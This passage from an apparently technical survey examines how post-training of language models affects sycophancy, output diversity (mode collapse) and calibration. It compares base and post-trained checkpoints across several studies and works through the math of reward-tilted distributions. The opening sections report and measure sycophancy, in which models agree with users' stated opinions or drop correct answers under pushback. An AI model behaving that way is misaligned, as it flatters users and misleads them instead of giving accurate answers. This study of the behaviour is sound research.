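| What the user does | Llama 3.1 8B base | Tülu 3 8B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an opinion, then asks for the model's (Yang and colleagues) | Agrees in 72% of cases | Agrees in 94% | Amplified |
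| Argues against a correct answer (Yang and colleagues) | Gives in in 59% | Gives in in 46% | Reduced |
| Objects without a reason (Yao and colleagues) | Gives in in at most 20%, however unsure it was | Gives in more often at every level of certainty | Introduced, or nearly so |

The results in the last two rows may be compatible, because the tests put different kinds of pressure on the model. In the last row, the user objected only with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". When the user instead named another answer, the Llama base model switched to it about half the time. Yang's test is closer to this second case, since it used arguments, some with invented credentials or citations. Yao and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours. All their base models deferred to claims in the prompt, while giving in to a bare objection came mostly from post-training. This distinction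 explains some of the confusion in the literature, but not the original dispute, because Perez and nostalgebraist both measured deference.

It doesn't fully fit Huang and Cai's results either. They found that most model lines already gave in to pressure before post-training. But the models had to defend a verdict that the researchers had written, and they might never have given that verdict themselves.

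### A change rate mixes two quantities

How often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's suggestion affects it and on how firmly it held the answer beforehand. Yao and colleagues measure these separately, using the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers:

gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

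A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts the log-odds by at least the original gap between the two answers. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.20, a gap of 1.10, while its post-trained version gives them 0.95 and 0.01, a gap of 4.55. Suggesting the wrong answer, with a shift of 2, flips the base model but not the post-trained one. Judged by flip rate, post-training has reduced sycophancy, even though the suggestion shifted both models by the same amount.

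Something similar happened in the real models. Post-training typically made the top answer's lead over the runner-up two to twenty times larger, while accuracy on most of the datasets changed by only a few points. When the suggestion came before the question, post-trained models changed their answers less often, even though the suggestion pushed them at least as hard. A fair comparison would match answers for which the top answer's lead was the same in both models.

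Some of the shift toward the suggested option also has nothing to do with the user's opinion. Just mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had between half and all of the effect of attributing it to a professor. Language models tend to repeat what is in the prompt, and without this control, researchers would count that repetition as deference.

Even when every checkpoint is available, percentages can mislead if they ignore the base model's score. Yang and colleagues argue that preference training plays a secondary role, partly because their SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score of the preference-trained ones. But on the opinion test, a model that ignores the user scores 50%, and the base models were already above 70%. Tülu 3 went from 72.1% to 84.8% with SFT and to 92.0% with DPO. The SFT score is 92% of the DPO score, yet DPO contributed more than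 a third of the gain over the base model (7.2 of 19.9 points). In OLMo 3, over half of the rise on this test came from the final RLVR stage.

### Unlike questions and noisy answers

Prefilled answers and the valid-mass check, which Ansari used for random numbers, help when an answer is a single number or letter. Open-ended tests are harder to match. In one test, Yang and colleagues asked for personal advice and had another language model judge whether the replies were sycophantic, for example by validating the user's feelings. Base models received a plain question-and-answer prompt because they have not learned the chat format that the later checkpoints use. They scored lowest for sycophancy, but some of their replies were garbled, and a garbled reply is unlikely to count as validation. When Yang and colleagues rescored the base models on coherent replies only, the models still scored lowest,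 at 41% to 53%, compared with 75% to 84% after SFT.

A more direct check is to run every checkpoint in both formats. Yao and colleagues did this and found that the chat format neither created nor removed the behaviour. They also excluded the OLMo-2 base model from the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter after the user's second message, so a rate for it would not have measured performance on the task.

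Noise is most misleading when the neutral score is 50%, as on Perez's test. An old base model that scores 48% may be unaffected by the user's views, or it may be failing to connect the biography with the question. Comparing the model with a larger one helps a little. For example, the GPT-4 base model's 56.7% makes it less likely that OpenAI's low scores came only from incompetence. A control question in the same format with a known answer helps more, and Huang and Cai flag checkpoints that fail one.

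Noise can also look like a distortion. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B flipped the planted verdict with a probability of 0.46 after a neutral remark that put no pressure on it. Without that baseline, flips at that rate would have counted as severe capitulation.

Temperature causes a similar problem when only one of the models is sampled at a low temperature, or when a study uses a different temperature from the study it is checking. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002 kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the narrator walking out. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported the same ending in six of ten samples from davinci, but at temperature 0.3. Odds of 3 to 1 between two tokens at temperature 1 become about 39 to 1 at 0.3. The samples therefore show that this was one of davinci's more likely endings, but not how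 varied its stories were at temperature 1.

### One training run is not a stage

A pair of checkpoints comes from one run of one recipe, and a different recipe with the same name can have the opposite effect. In Yang's test of arguments against a correct answer, preference training lowered the rate for Tülu 3 from 50.9% to 45.1% and raised it for OLMo 3 from 60.5% to 63.8%. Huang and Cai compared base and final models in 29 lines and found a median change in capitulation of 0.11, with increases in some lines and decreases in others. A well-chosen pair could therefore easily support the claim that post-training increases sycophancy or the claim that it reduces it.

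Models with the same base can also give way to pressure on different questions. In the peanut story, disagreement raised the probability of a flip from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes-3, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. In Meta's own assistant, built on the same base, it rose only from 0.49 to 0.60. Huang and Cai also tried to predict the fifth of questions on which the final Tülu 3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. A list from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct and one from a sibling model was 50% correct, compared with 20% for a random list. An auditor who cannot get a model's earlier checkpoints therefore cannot simply substitute those of a related model.

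Retraining with the same recipe but a different random seed may also change the outcome, and the usual error bars do not cover this. Huang and Cai's intervals, for instance, describe variation between questions, not between training runs. The practical remedy is to compare several model lines from different developers and see whether the change goes in the same direction in each.

### The limit on access

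Most of these remedies require checkpoints that outsiders can run, and those come mainly from open-weight families. OpenAI withdrew code-davinci-002 in 2023 and did not offer the GPT-4 base model to the general public. Only a few open-model developers release a checkpoint for every stage together with the training recipe. Yang's study uses models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from three families released this way.

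Yao and colleagues repeated part of their work on models of up to 72 billion parameters, and both the push and the gain in firmness from post-training persisted. Trinity is larger still. But the strongest closed models differ from all of these in data, post-training and size. Unless their developers run and publish the comparisons, claims about which stage produced those models' habits are extrapolations from open models.

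## Entropy collapse: why post-training narrows outputs and at which stage

Post-training narrows stories, summaries and solutions to math problems, as well as random numbers. If a base model is given the same request sixteen times, its answers usually differ considerably, while a post-trained model often gives the same answer in different words. Researchers call this concentration of the output distribution on a few answers entropy collapse, or mode collapse. It comes partly from the training objectives and partly from the data.

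### What the training objectives ask for

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. If the data contain one response to a prompt, the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. If they contain 23 equally frequent responses, the loss is lowest when each gets a probability of 1/23. Any probability the model gives to a good response missing from the data increases the loss.

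All of this is true of pretraining as well, where most contexts occur only once. But pretraining text is so varied that similar contexts have many different continuations, and the model generalises from them. SFT datasets are far smaller and more uniform. If a single assistant wrote all the responses, similar prompts have similar responses, and the model generalises from this uniformity. So how much SFT narrows outputs should depend on how varied the responses are.

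With reward training, the optimum also depends on the starting model. As described earlier, the usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a short proof of what maximises it. If P is the new distribution over responses and P₀ the starting one, then −KL(P ‖ P₀) equals the entropy of P plus the average of log P₀ under P. Substituting this into the objective and setting the derivatives to zero gives

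P(a) = P₀(a) × exp( r(a) / β ) / Z

where r(a) is the reward for response a, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose two answers are equally likely in the starting model and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds between them become e^1, or 2.7 to 1 (73% to 27%). With β = 0.02, they become e^5, or 148 to 1 (99.3% to 0.7%). A corollary of the proof is that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero, which the paper describes as preventing mode collapse. This is true only in a narrow sense, since at β = 0.02 a user would see the lower-reward answer about once in 150 attempts.

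Another common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose there are a hundred possible answers, and a target distribution puts almost half its probability on each of two good answers and 0.01% on each of the other 98. Suppose also that a crude model can only be narrow, with all its probability on one of the two good answers, or broad, with 1% on each of the hundred. KL(target ‖ model) is infinite for the narrow model and 3.8 for the broad one, so minimizing it produces the broad model. This direction is called mass-covering. KL(model ‖ target) is 0.7 for the narrow model and 4.4 for the broad one, so minimizing it produces a model that gives one good answer and never the other. This direction is called mode-seeking.

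Pretraining and SFT minimise the mass-covering divergence. Reward training minimises the mode-seeking one, because its objective equals a constant minus β × KL(P ‖ P*), where P* is the optimum given above. The direction matters only when the model cannot match its target. In the example with β = 0.02, the target itself is split 99.3% to 0.7%, so the narrowness comes from the target and changing the divergence would not remove it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) for a similar point, that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty specifies single-peaked targets by construction.

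Many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty. With a penalty, two equally rewarded answers keep their starting ratio at the optimum, because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. Without one, the likelier answer can pull ahead even though the rewards are equal, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show for an idealised model. There, the log of the ratio between answers i and j changes at the rate

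P(i) × A(i) − P(j) × A(j)

where A is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and earn a reward of 1, while wrong answers hold the remaining 0.5 and earn nothing. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the terms are 0.15 and 0.10 and the gap widens. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable. With tied rewards, however, the advantage shrinks as the wrong answers disappear, so the drift slows down. How far it gets in a real training run is an empirical question.

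### A reward for familiar text

RLHF and DPO train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) calls this typicality bias. According to the summary in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this bias means that mode collapse comes partly from the preference data, not only from the algorithm.

The tilt formula shows what such a bias would do. A base model's log-probability is a reasonable measure of how typical a text is, so suppose that, among answers of equal quality, the reward is α × log P₀(a). The exponential factor then becomes P₀(a) raised to the power α/β, and the optimum is

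P(a) = P₀(a)^(1 + α/β) / Z

If α is three times β, the power is 4. A starting split of 60/40 becomes 0.6⁴ to 0.4⁴, or 0.130 to 0.026, which is about 84/16 after renormalizing. The first answer gains probability only because the base model already made it more likely, so this happens even if nobody prefers its content. The effect is the same as sampling whole responses at a temperature of one quarter.

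Zhang and colleagues also proposed a prompt that works around the problem. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, for example, with their probabilities, and then draws one from the list. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) quotes their findings that a diversity score fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO and that the prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This suggests that much of the missing variety is still in the model, but that a plain request no longer brings it out.

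### An amplified distortion has no unique split

In the 84/16 example, suppose the right split is 50/50. The base model is then 10 points too high on the first answer, and the post-trained model is 34 points too high. There is no single correct way to divide those 34 points between pretraining and post-training, because the base model's lean and the reward multiply each other. Without the reward, 10 points would remain, so the reward is responsible for 24. But if the base model had started at 50/50, the same reward would have left it there, so by the same test the lean is responsible for all 34. The two shares add up to 58 points, more than the whole distortion.

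The "amplified" verdict is still right about timing, but the size of the increase depends on both the base model and the reward. The same reward would turn a 70/30 split into 97/3, an increase of 27 points. If a reward instead favours one answer regardless of how likely it was, the log-odds after training equal the starting log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. The contributions of the base model and the reward can then be measured separately in log-odds, though still not in percentage points.

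Clay and colleagues tested this dependence by changing the base model and keeping the reward fixed. They made two altered versions of each model. They fine-tuned one on data in which the film quotation mentioned earlier made up a fifth of the examples, to make it more likely to produce the quotation. For the other, they reversed the training signal until the quotation almost never appeared. They then trained all versions with the same kind of reinforcement learning, rewarding only the exact quotation.

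| Model | Unaltered | Probability raised | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% → 0.7% | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0% → 0% |

Each cell gives the share of samples with the quotation before and after reinforcement learning. The same reward left the quotation at zero or brought it to nearly every sample, depending on the starting distribution. A competition mathematics problem gave similar results. An unaltered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3.9% to 10.2% correct, while a version with a raised starting probability went from 26.6% to 85.9%. Changing the reward to give partial credit for intermediate steps had just as large an effect, bringing the unaltered model to 92.2%.

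These experiments are extreme because they reward a single string or a single problem, while ordinary post-training covers many prompts. Clay and colleagues therefore also varied the prompts, using random rewards. With 100 mathematics prompts, the entropy of OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint fell slightly, and its accuracy on the grade-school problems of GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32%. With 10,000 mixed prompts, entropy rose and performance collapsed on every benchmark they tracked. So reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model's outputs, and low entropy alone is poor evidence of which training method produced it.

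### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF made summaries less varied, both for a single input and across inputs. Later studies disagreed about the stage. Some blamed DPO for repetitive stories, others blamed SFT for repetitive reasoning, and they used different models and data. Karouzos and colleagues instead followed one family, Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, whose developers released the checkpoint after every stage of three separate lineages:

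- Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR follow.
- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT data come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and it then goes through DPO and RLVR too.
- RL-Zero is a set of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

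For each of 15 tasks, they drew 16 answers per prompt and removed any reasoning. They converted each final answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the 16 answers, which is 0 if they all mean the same thing. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the tasks.

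| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think lineage lost most of its variety at SFT and little after that, whereas Instruct also lost a good part at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Think's SFT data came from two teachers whose similar training led them to give similar answers. This left little variety for DPO to remove, while Instruct entered DPO with more.

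Instruct-SFT, shown in the Instruct row, started from Think-SFT rather than the base model. Think's SFT had cut diversity to 38% of the base model's, and Instruct's SFT raised it to 62%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Think-SFT had 34% of the base model's diversity and Instruct-SFT had 93%. The same training method narrowed the model with one dataset and broadened it with another, which is good evidence against blaming SFT as such. It is weaker evidence that the number of teachers is what matters, because the datasets also differ in other ways. For instance, Instruct's data contain no reasoning traces and include examples of calling external tools.

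The shared ancestry also weakens another conclusion of the paper, that data affect when diversity falls but not how far. Think and Instruct end up close together, at 38% and 34%, but they share a base model, an SFT checkpoint, the pool of prompts for DPO and the final training method, so the two results are not independent.

RL-Zero's 93% fits poorly with the prediction that reward training without a KL penalty must cause collapse. However, these models had also improved little on many of the tasks. On GSM8K they got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, so part of their variety may have survived because training changed them little. But after longer training on code, one RL-Zero model solved about 67% of HumanEval programming problems, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. The structure of its correct programs was almost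 as varied as the base model's (0.576 against 0.590), although their embeddings were closer together (0.124 against 0.168). A model can therefore become much more skilled without narrowing severely, at least on this one task.

The averages obscure how diversity changes on individual tasks. On GSM8K, Instruct lost 39% of its diversity at SFT, regained 21% at DPO and lost 37% at RLVR. The result also depends on how diversity is measured. In story writing, the semantic diversity of Think's answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording, which counts distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

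All models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. When Karouzos and colleagues reran the base model at 1.0, they found that the lower temperature had reduced its semantic diversity by 11% on average. This is small next to a loss of 62%, but it means that the base model's diversity is slightly higher than the table shows. They did not report the same check for the later checkpoints, so the split between stages could look somewhat different at a temperature of 1.0.

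### Is the reasoning format to blame?

The Think models might give similar answers because they reason their way to the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues prefilled an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer without reasoning first. If the reasoning caused the narrowing, the answers should have become more varied again.

On most tasks, skipping the reasoning did not restore diversity. Diversity on GSM8K stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the base model, while accuracy fell by 18 points. Summaries were an exception. Diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 for summaries of Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and roughly doubled for news summaries. The paper concludes that the collapse is in the model's weights and that skipping the reasoning recovers no diversity on any task, but the summary scores contradict the second claim.

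The summaries also got worse without reasoning. For the Reddit posts, a language model judge preferred Think's summary to a human-written reference 38% of the time with reasoning and 12.5% without it, so some of the recovered variety may come from summaries that are bad in different ways. The test also put these models in an unusual situation, because they had learned to reason before answering. It shows that the reasoning format is not the main cause of the narrowing on mathematics, code and open-ended questions, but the cause for summaries remains unclear.

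### How much of the lost variety was useful?

If a base model gives ten different wrong answers to a problem, removing them reduces variety but loses nothing useful. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that much of the apparent loss of variety comes from removing bad answers like these. If so, that part of the loss shouldn't be called a distortion, at least when the reference is correct answers.

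Karouzos and colleagues tested the idea on six tasks with checkable answers, by measuring diversity once over all answers and once over only the correct ones. On GSM8K, Think's diversity over all answers was 0.121 below the base model's. Among correct answers it was 0.085 lower, so about 70% of the drop remained after removing the errors. They summarise the share that remains as follows:

| Task | Share of the loss that persists among correct answers |
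|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% |

The scores they list for the final Think model imply higher shares for IFEval, mathematics and MBPP (about 65% for MBPP), but the order is the same. The base model's figure also comes from a smaller and probably easier set of problems, because the calculation needs at least two correct answers per problem. With those reservations, Lake and colleagues seem mostly right about HumanEval and mostly wrong about following instructions.

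Varied outputs are useful when a model can attempt a problem several times. With 16 attempts per GSM8K problem, every model in the study found the right answer at least once on 94% to 97% of problems. Voting, which takes the most common answer, raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its wrong answers differed while its correct answers agreed. It added only 0.4 points to Think's accuracy of 93%. Think had less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics both scored about 49%. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct solutions were twice as varied.

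Voting lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA for nearly every model, including the base model, because the most common answer was often a misconception.

Liu measured the loss of variety on TruthfulQA by drawing ten answers to each question and grouping those that shared enough word pairs. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 groups and the post-trained version 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group on 1.0% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the post-trained model. The grouping depends on wording as well as content, so answers in different groups can express the same belief. Most of the questions have few defensible answers, so many of the base model's alternatives must have been paraphrases or mistakes. Even so, disagreement among samples can show a user that the model is uncertain, and that signal disappears when all ten answers match.

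Stories have no correct answer to filter by. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, rated the final Think and Instruct models' stories above the base model's 97% of the time, though their semantic diversity had fallen by 63%. The judge is also post-trained, so it may be biased toward stories like theirs. Post-training helps a reader who wants one good story, but it may not help someone who wants a hundred different ones.

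### SFT or DPO?

Liu also followed a second lineage, from a Mistral base model to the assistant Zephyr, and concludes that there, unlike in the Think results, DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group was 0.0% in the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The average entropy per token fell from 1.175 to 1.055 with SFT and to 0.776 with DPO. These figures support a milder claim, that most of the collapse came at the DPO stage, since SFT accounts for more than a third of the rise in single-group questions and about 30% of the drop in entropy.

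The severity also varied widely between models. The rate was 28.5% for Qwen3-14B, 5.5% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.5% for Tülu 3, although Tülu 3 had been trained with both DPO and RLVR. The name of a training stage is therefore a poor guide to how much variety it removes.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested the role of SFT data more cleanly. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied several kinds of post-training to the same checkpoints. They then measured the chance of at least one correct answer in 1 attempt and in 32. If post-training only makes already likely answers more likely, that chance should rise for 1 attempt but not for 32.

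On GSM8K, reinforcement learning after SFT raised accuracy at 1 attempt but lowered it at 32. The same reinforcement learning applied directly to a base checkpoint improved both, which is consistent with RL-Zero's wide spread. Bansal and colleagues infer that SFT is what restricts the later stage. Their SFT data normally contained one solution per problem. When they used all available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone gave better results at 32 attempts than reinforcement learning did. This is expected, because the SFT loss is lowest when the model spreads probability over every solution in the data. However, the larger dataset also contained far more text, which may have contributed to the improvement.

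The study is limited to mathematics and a small model. Reinforcement learning failed with certain random seeds for some very early checkpoints, and those runs are not included in the reported averages. Success within 32 attempts measures how many problems a model can solve, which is related to the variety of its outputs but not the same.

### Findings that seem to point the other way

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared how often 24 features of writing, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in model outputs and in human text. The difference between the base and post-trained versions was not statistically significant in any of the four model pairs tested (p > 0.25 for each). Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the stylistic distortion worse.

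The averages behind this result are less conclusive. A value of 1 would mean the features were, on average, as frequent as in human text.

| Pair | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% |

Three of the four averages more than doubled, but the increases were not statistically significant because a few extreme features dominate each average. The post-trained OLMo model used headers about 2,100 times as often as the human baseline, which accounts for about 87 of its 104.6 average. A test on 24 numbers this uneven could miss even a large effect, so the result does not show that the base and post-trained versions are alike. The evidence is stronger that the base models already departed from ordinary human text, but that comparison is also rough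 because the baseline for most models was a public dataset, not their own training corpus. Overusing headers is also different from giving the same answer every time, and a model could do either without the other.

A more serious challenge is that post-trained models usually write longer answers, and many measures of diversity penalise long texts. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, therefore estimated the entropy of the entire output, including the uncertainty about when it ends. They sampled 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task from three pairs of models.

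Entropy per token fell in all twelve combinations of model and task. Total entropy also fell on mathematics, code and sentence completion, by 27% to 97%. On stories, total entropy fell by 64% for Llama-3.1-8B, barely changed for Qwen3-8B and rose by 29% for Gemma-3-12B. Gemma's total rose because its stories got longer. The published figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,120 while entropy per token fell by roughly 60%, so the added length more than offset the narrower choice at each token.

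Cheng and colleagues also found that long answers are less prone to repetition after post-training. In base models, longer outputs tended to have less entropy per token, a sign of repetition. Post-training raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in 11 of the 12 combinations. After post-training, a given increase in entropy per token also went with an almost three times larger increase in semantic diversity than in base models, on the logit scale of their regression.

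Despite that steeper slope, post-trained models had less semantic diversity than base models at average entropy and equal length in the same regression, and their entropy was usually lower to begin with. Still, the study gives reason not to treat every lost unit of entropy as lost content. Some of a base model's entropy comes from rambling or from variations in wording that leave the meaning unchanged, and a comparison based only on entropy per token counts all of it as variety.

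## Calibration before and after post-training

For factual questions, a model should be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its answers are right. It can be calibrated even if it puts nearly all its probability on one answer, as long as that answer is nearly always right. Base models are usually well calibrated, while post-trained models are usually overconfident. One theory of why this happens also predicts which training methods should cause the overconfidence.

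### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and its confidence is the probability it gives to the option it chooses.

| Questions | Confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.98 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. These three lie below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here it is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.205.

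A model can push its ECE towards zero simply by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Two other measures help detect this. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table compares the model above with two others that give the same 100 answers.

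| Confidence in the three groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.87, 0.57 | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.68 |
| 0.66 throughout | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

The first two models have the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The overconfident model separates its right answers from its wrong ones as well as the other does, but its confidences are too high. The third model has a perfect ECE, but its confidences don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

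### Confidence in a token, in a meaning and in words

In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the token "A" or "B" is the model's confidence in that answer. This does not work for open questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different texts with the same meaning. A researcher can instead sample many answers, group those that mean the same and use the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of 50 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Calibration measured with this confidence is called semantic calibration.

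A model can also state its confidence in words, for example "I am 80% sure". Most chatbot users see only this kind of confidence, and it may differ from the other two.

### Why next-token training should produce calibration

Base models are not trained to judge how likely their answers are to be right, so their calibration needs explaining, especially for whole answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) propose that if a model were miscalibrated, an easy change would lower its loss, and pretraining should already have made that change.

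Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If the model lowered the probability of every phrasing of that meaning until the total was 60%, the part of the loss that depends on the split between that meaning and all others would fall from 0.696 to 0.673.

The first step, which the paper proves, is that a model's confidence in its top answer is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. An adjustment multiplies the probability of every text that expresses the top answer by a factor e^t, much as a reward does in the formula for reward training, and rescales the total to 1. The value of t may depend only on how confident the model is. At t = 0, the slope of the loss is

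average confidence − accuracy

for the questions at that confidence level. In the example it is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. If the slope is zero at every level, the model is calibrated. Because of the curve's shape (it is convex), larger adjustments can't help either.

The second step is a conjecture. It assumes that a base model has already made any adjustment it could easily learn. An earlier theorem supports this in an idealised case where training finds the lowest loss that a certain family of networks can reach. The assumption is fairly modest, since it doesn't require the model to be optimal in any wider sense. But it has to hold for the kind of question in the test, not just on average over the training corpus.

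The third step is about which adjustments are easy. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it may have to change the probability of opening with "The" or "It's". To do that, it needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such an estimate is available at every point in the answer, a small circuit on top of the model can compute the adjusted token probabilities. The proof shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but it is still a conjecture that a network would learn it in training.

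If all three steps hold, a base model should be calibrated whenever it can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. It does not have to know which answer is correct. This leads to three predictions:

- Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence.
- Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR have no such guarantee, because these methods do not minimise the cross-entropy loss. They may still happen to be calibrated.
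- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before its answer, can break calibration even in a base model, because the model often can't predict the answer until it has worked through the steps.

Rewards for correctness push models towards overconfidence. Suppose a model's evidence makes answer A right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. If the model gives the two answers in those proportions, it is rewarded 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always answers A, it is rewarded 60% of the time. Reward training therefore favours a model that gives A in every sample, with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%.

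### The test on four model families

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions, including SimpleQA, whose makers chose questions that were hard for language models. Every prompt included five solved examples, and the researchers sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families (the paper's text says "Gemini", but its list of models shows that this means Gemma, Google's open-weight line). All four families included base checkpoints, more than two dozen in total, so the test of the first prediction did not rely on one developer's training data.

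Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models with less than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. This fits the theory, which requires only that a model can predict its own answers. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

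With chain of thought, the base models were instead underconfident on mathematics. The most common answer to a GSM8K problem was nearly always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the samples. The same pattern explains why voting helped the Olmo 3 base model so much in the experiments of Karouzos and colleagues.

The most direct test of the mechanism used five Qwen2.5 base models. For each model and answer style, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. The model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted this distribution well, and poorly calibrated where it failed, which was mainly in the chain-of-thought cases but also for the smallest model when it answered in sentences. This is better evidence than the general pattern because the add-on did not need the correct answers, but it is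 still a correlation across 15 points on one dataset.

### What post-training does

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included reliability diagrams for the model before and after post-training. The results lay close to the diagonal before post-training and clearly departed from it afterward. Few developers have repeated this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine later model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results. Recent evidence comes from outside researchers working with open-weight models.

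The clearest figures are from *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), which tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. To separate the effect of training from the effect of format, the paper tested each post-trained model twice, first with the same plain prompt as its base model and then with the same questions in its chat format. The table shows the ECE.

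| Pair | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
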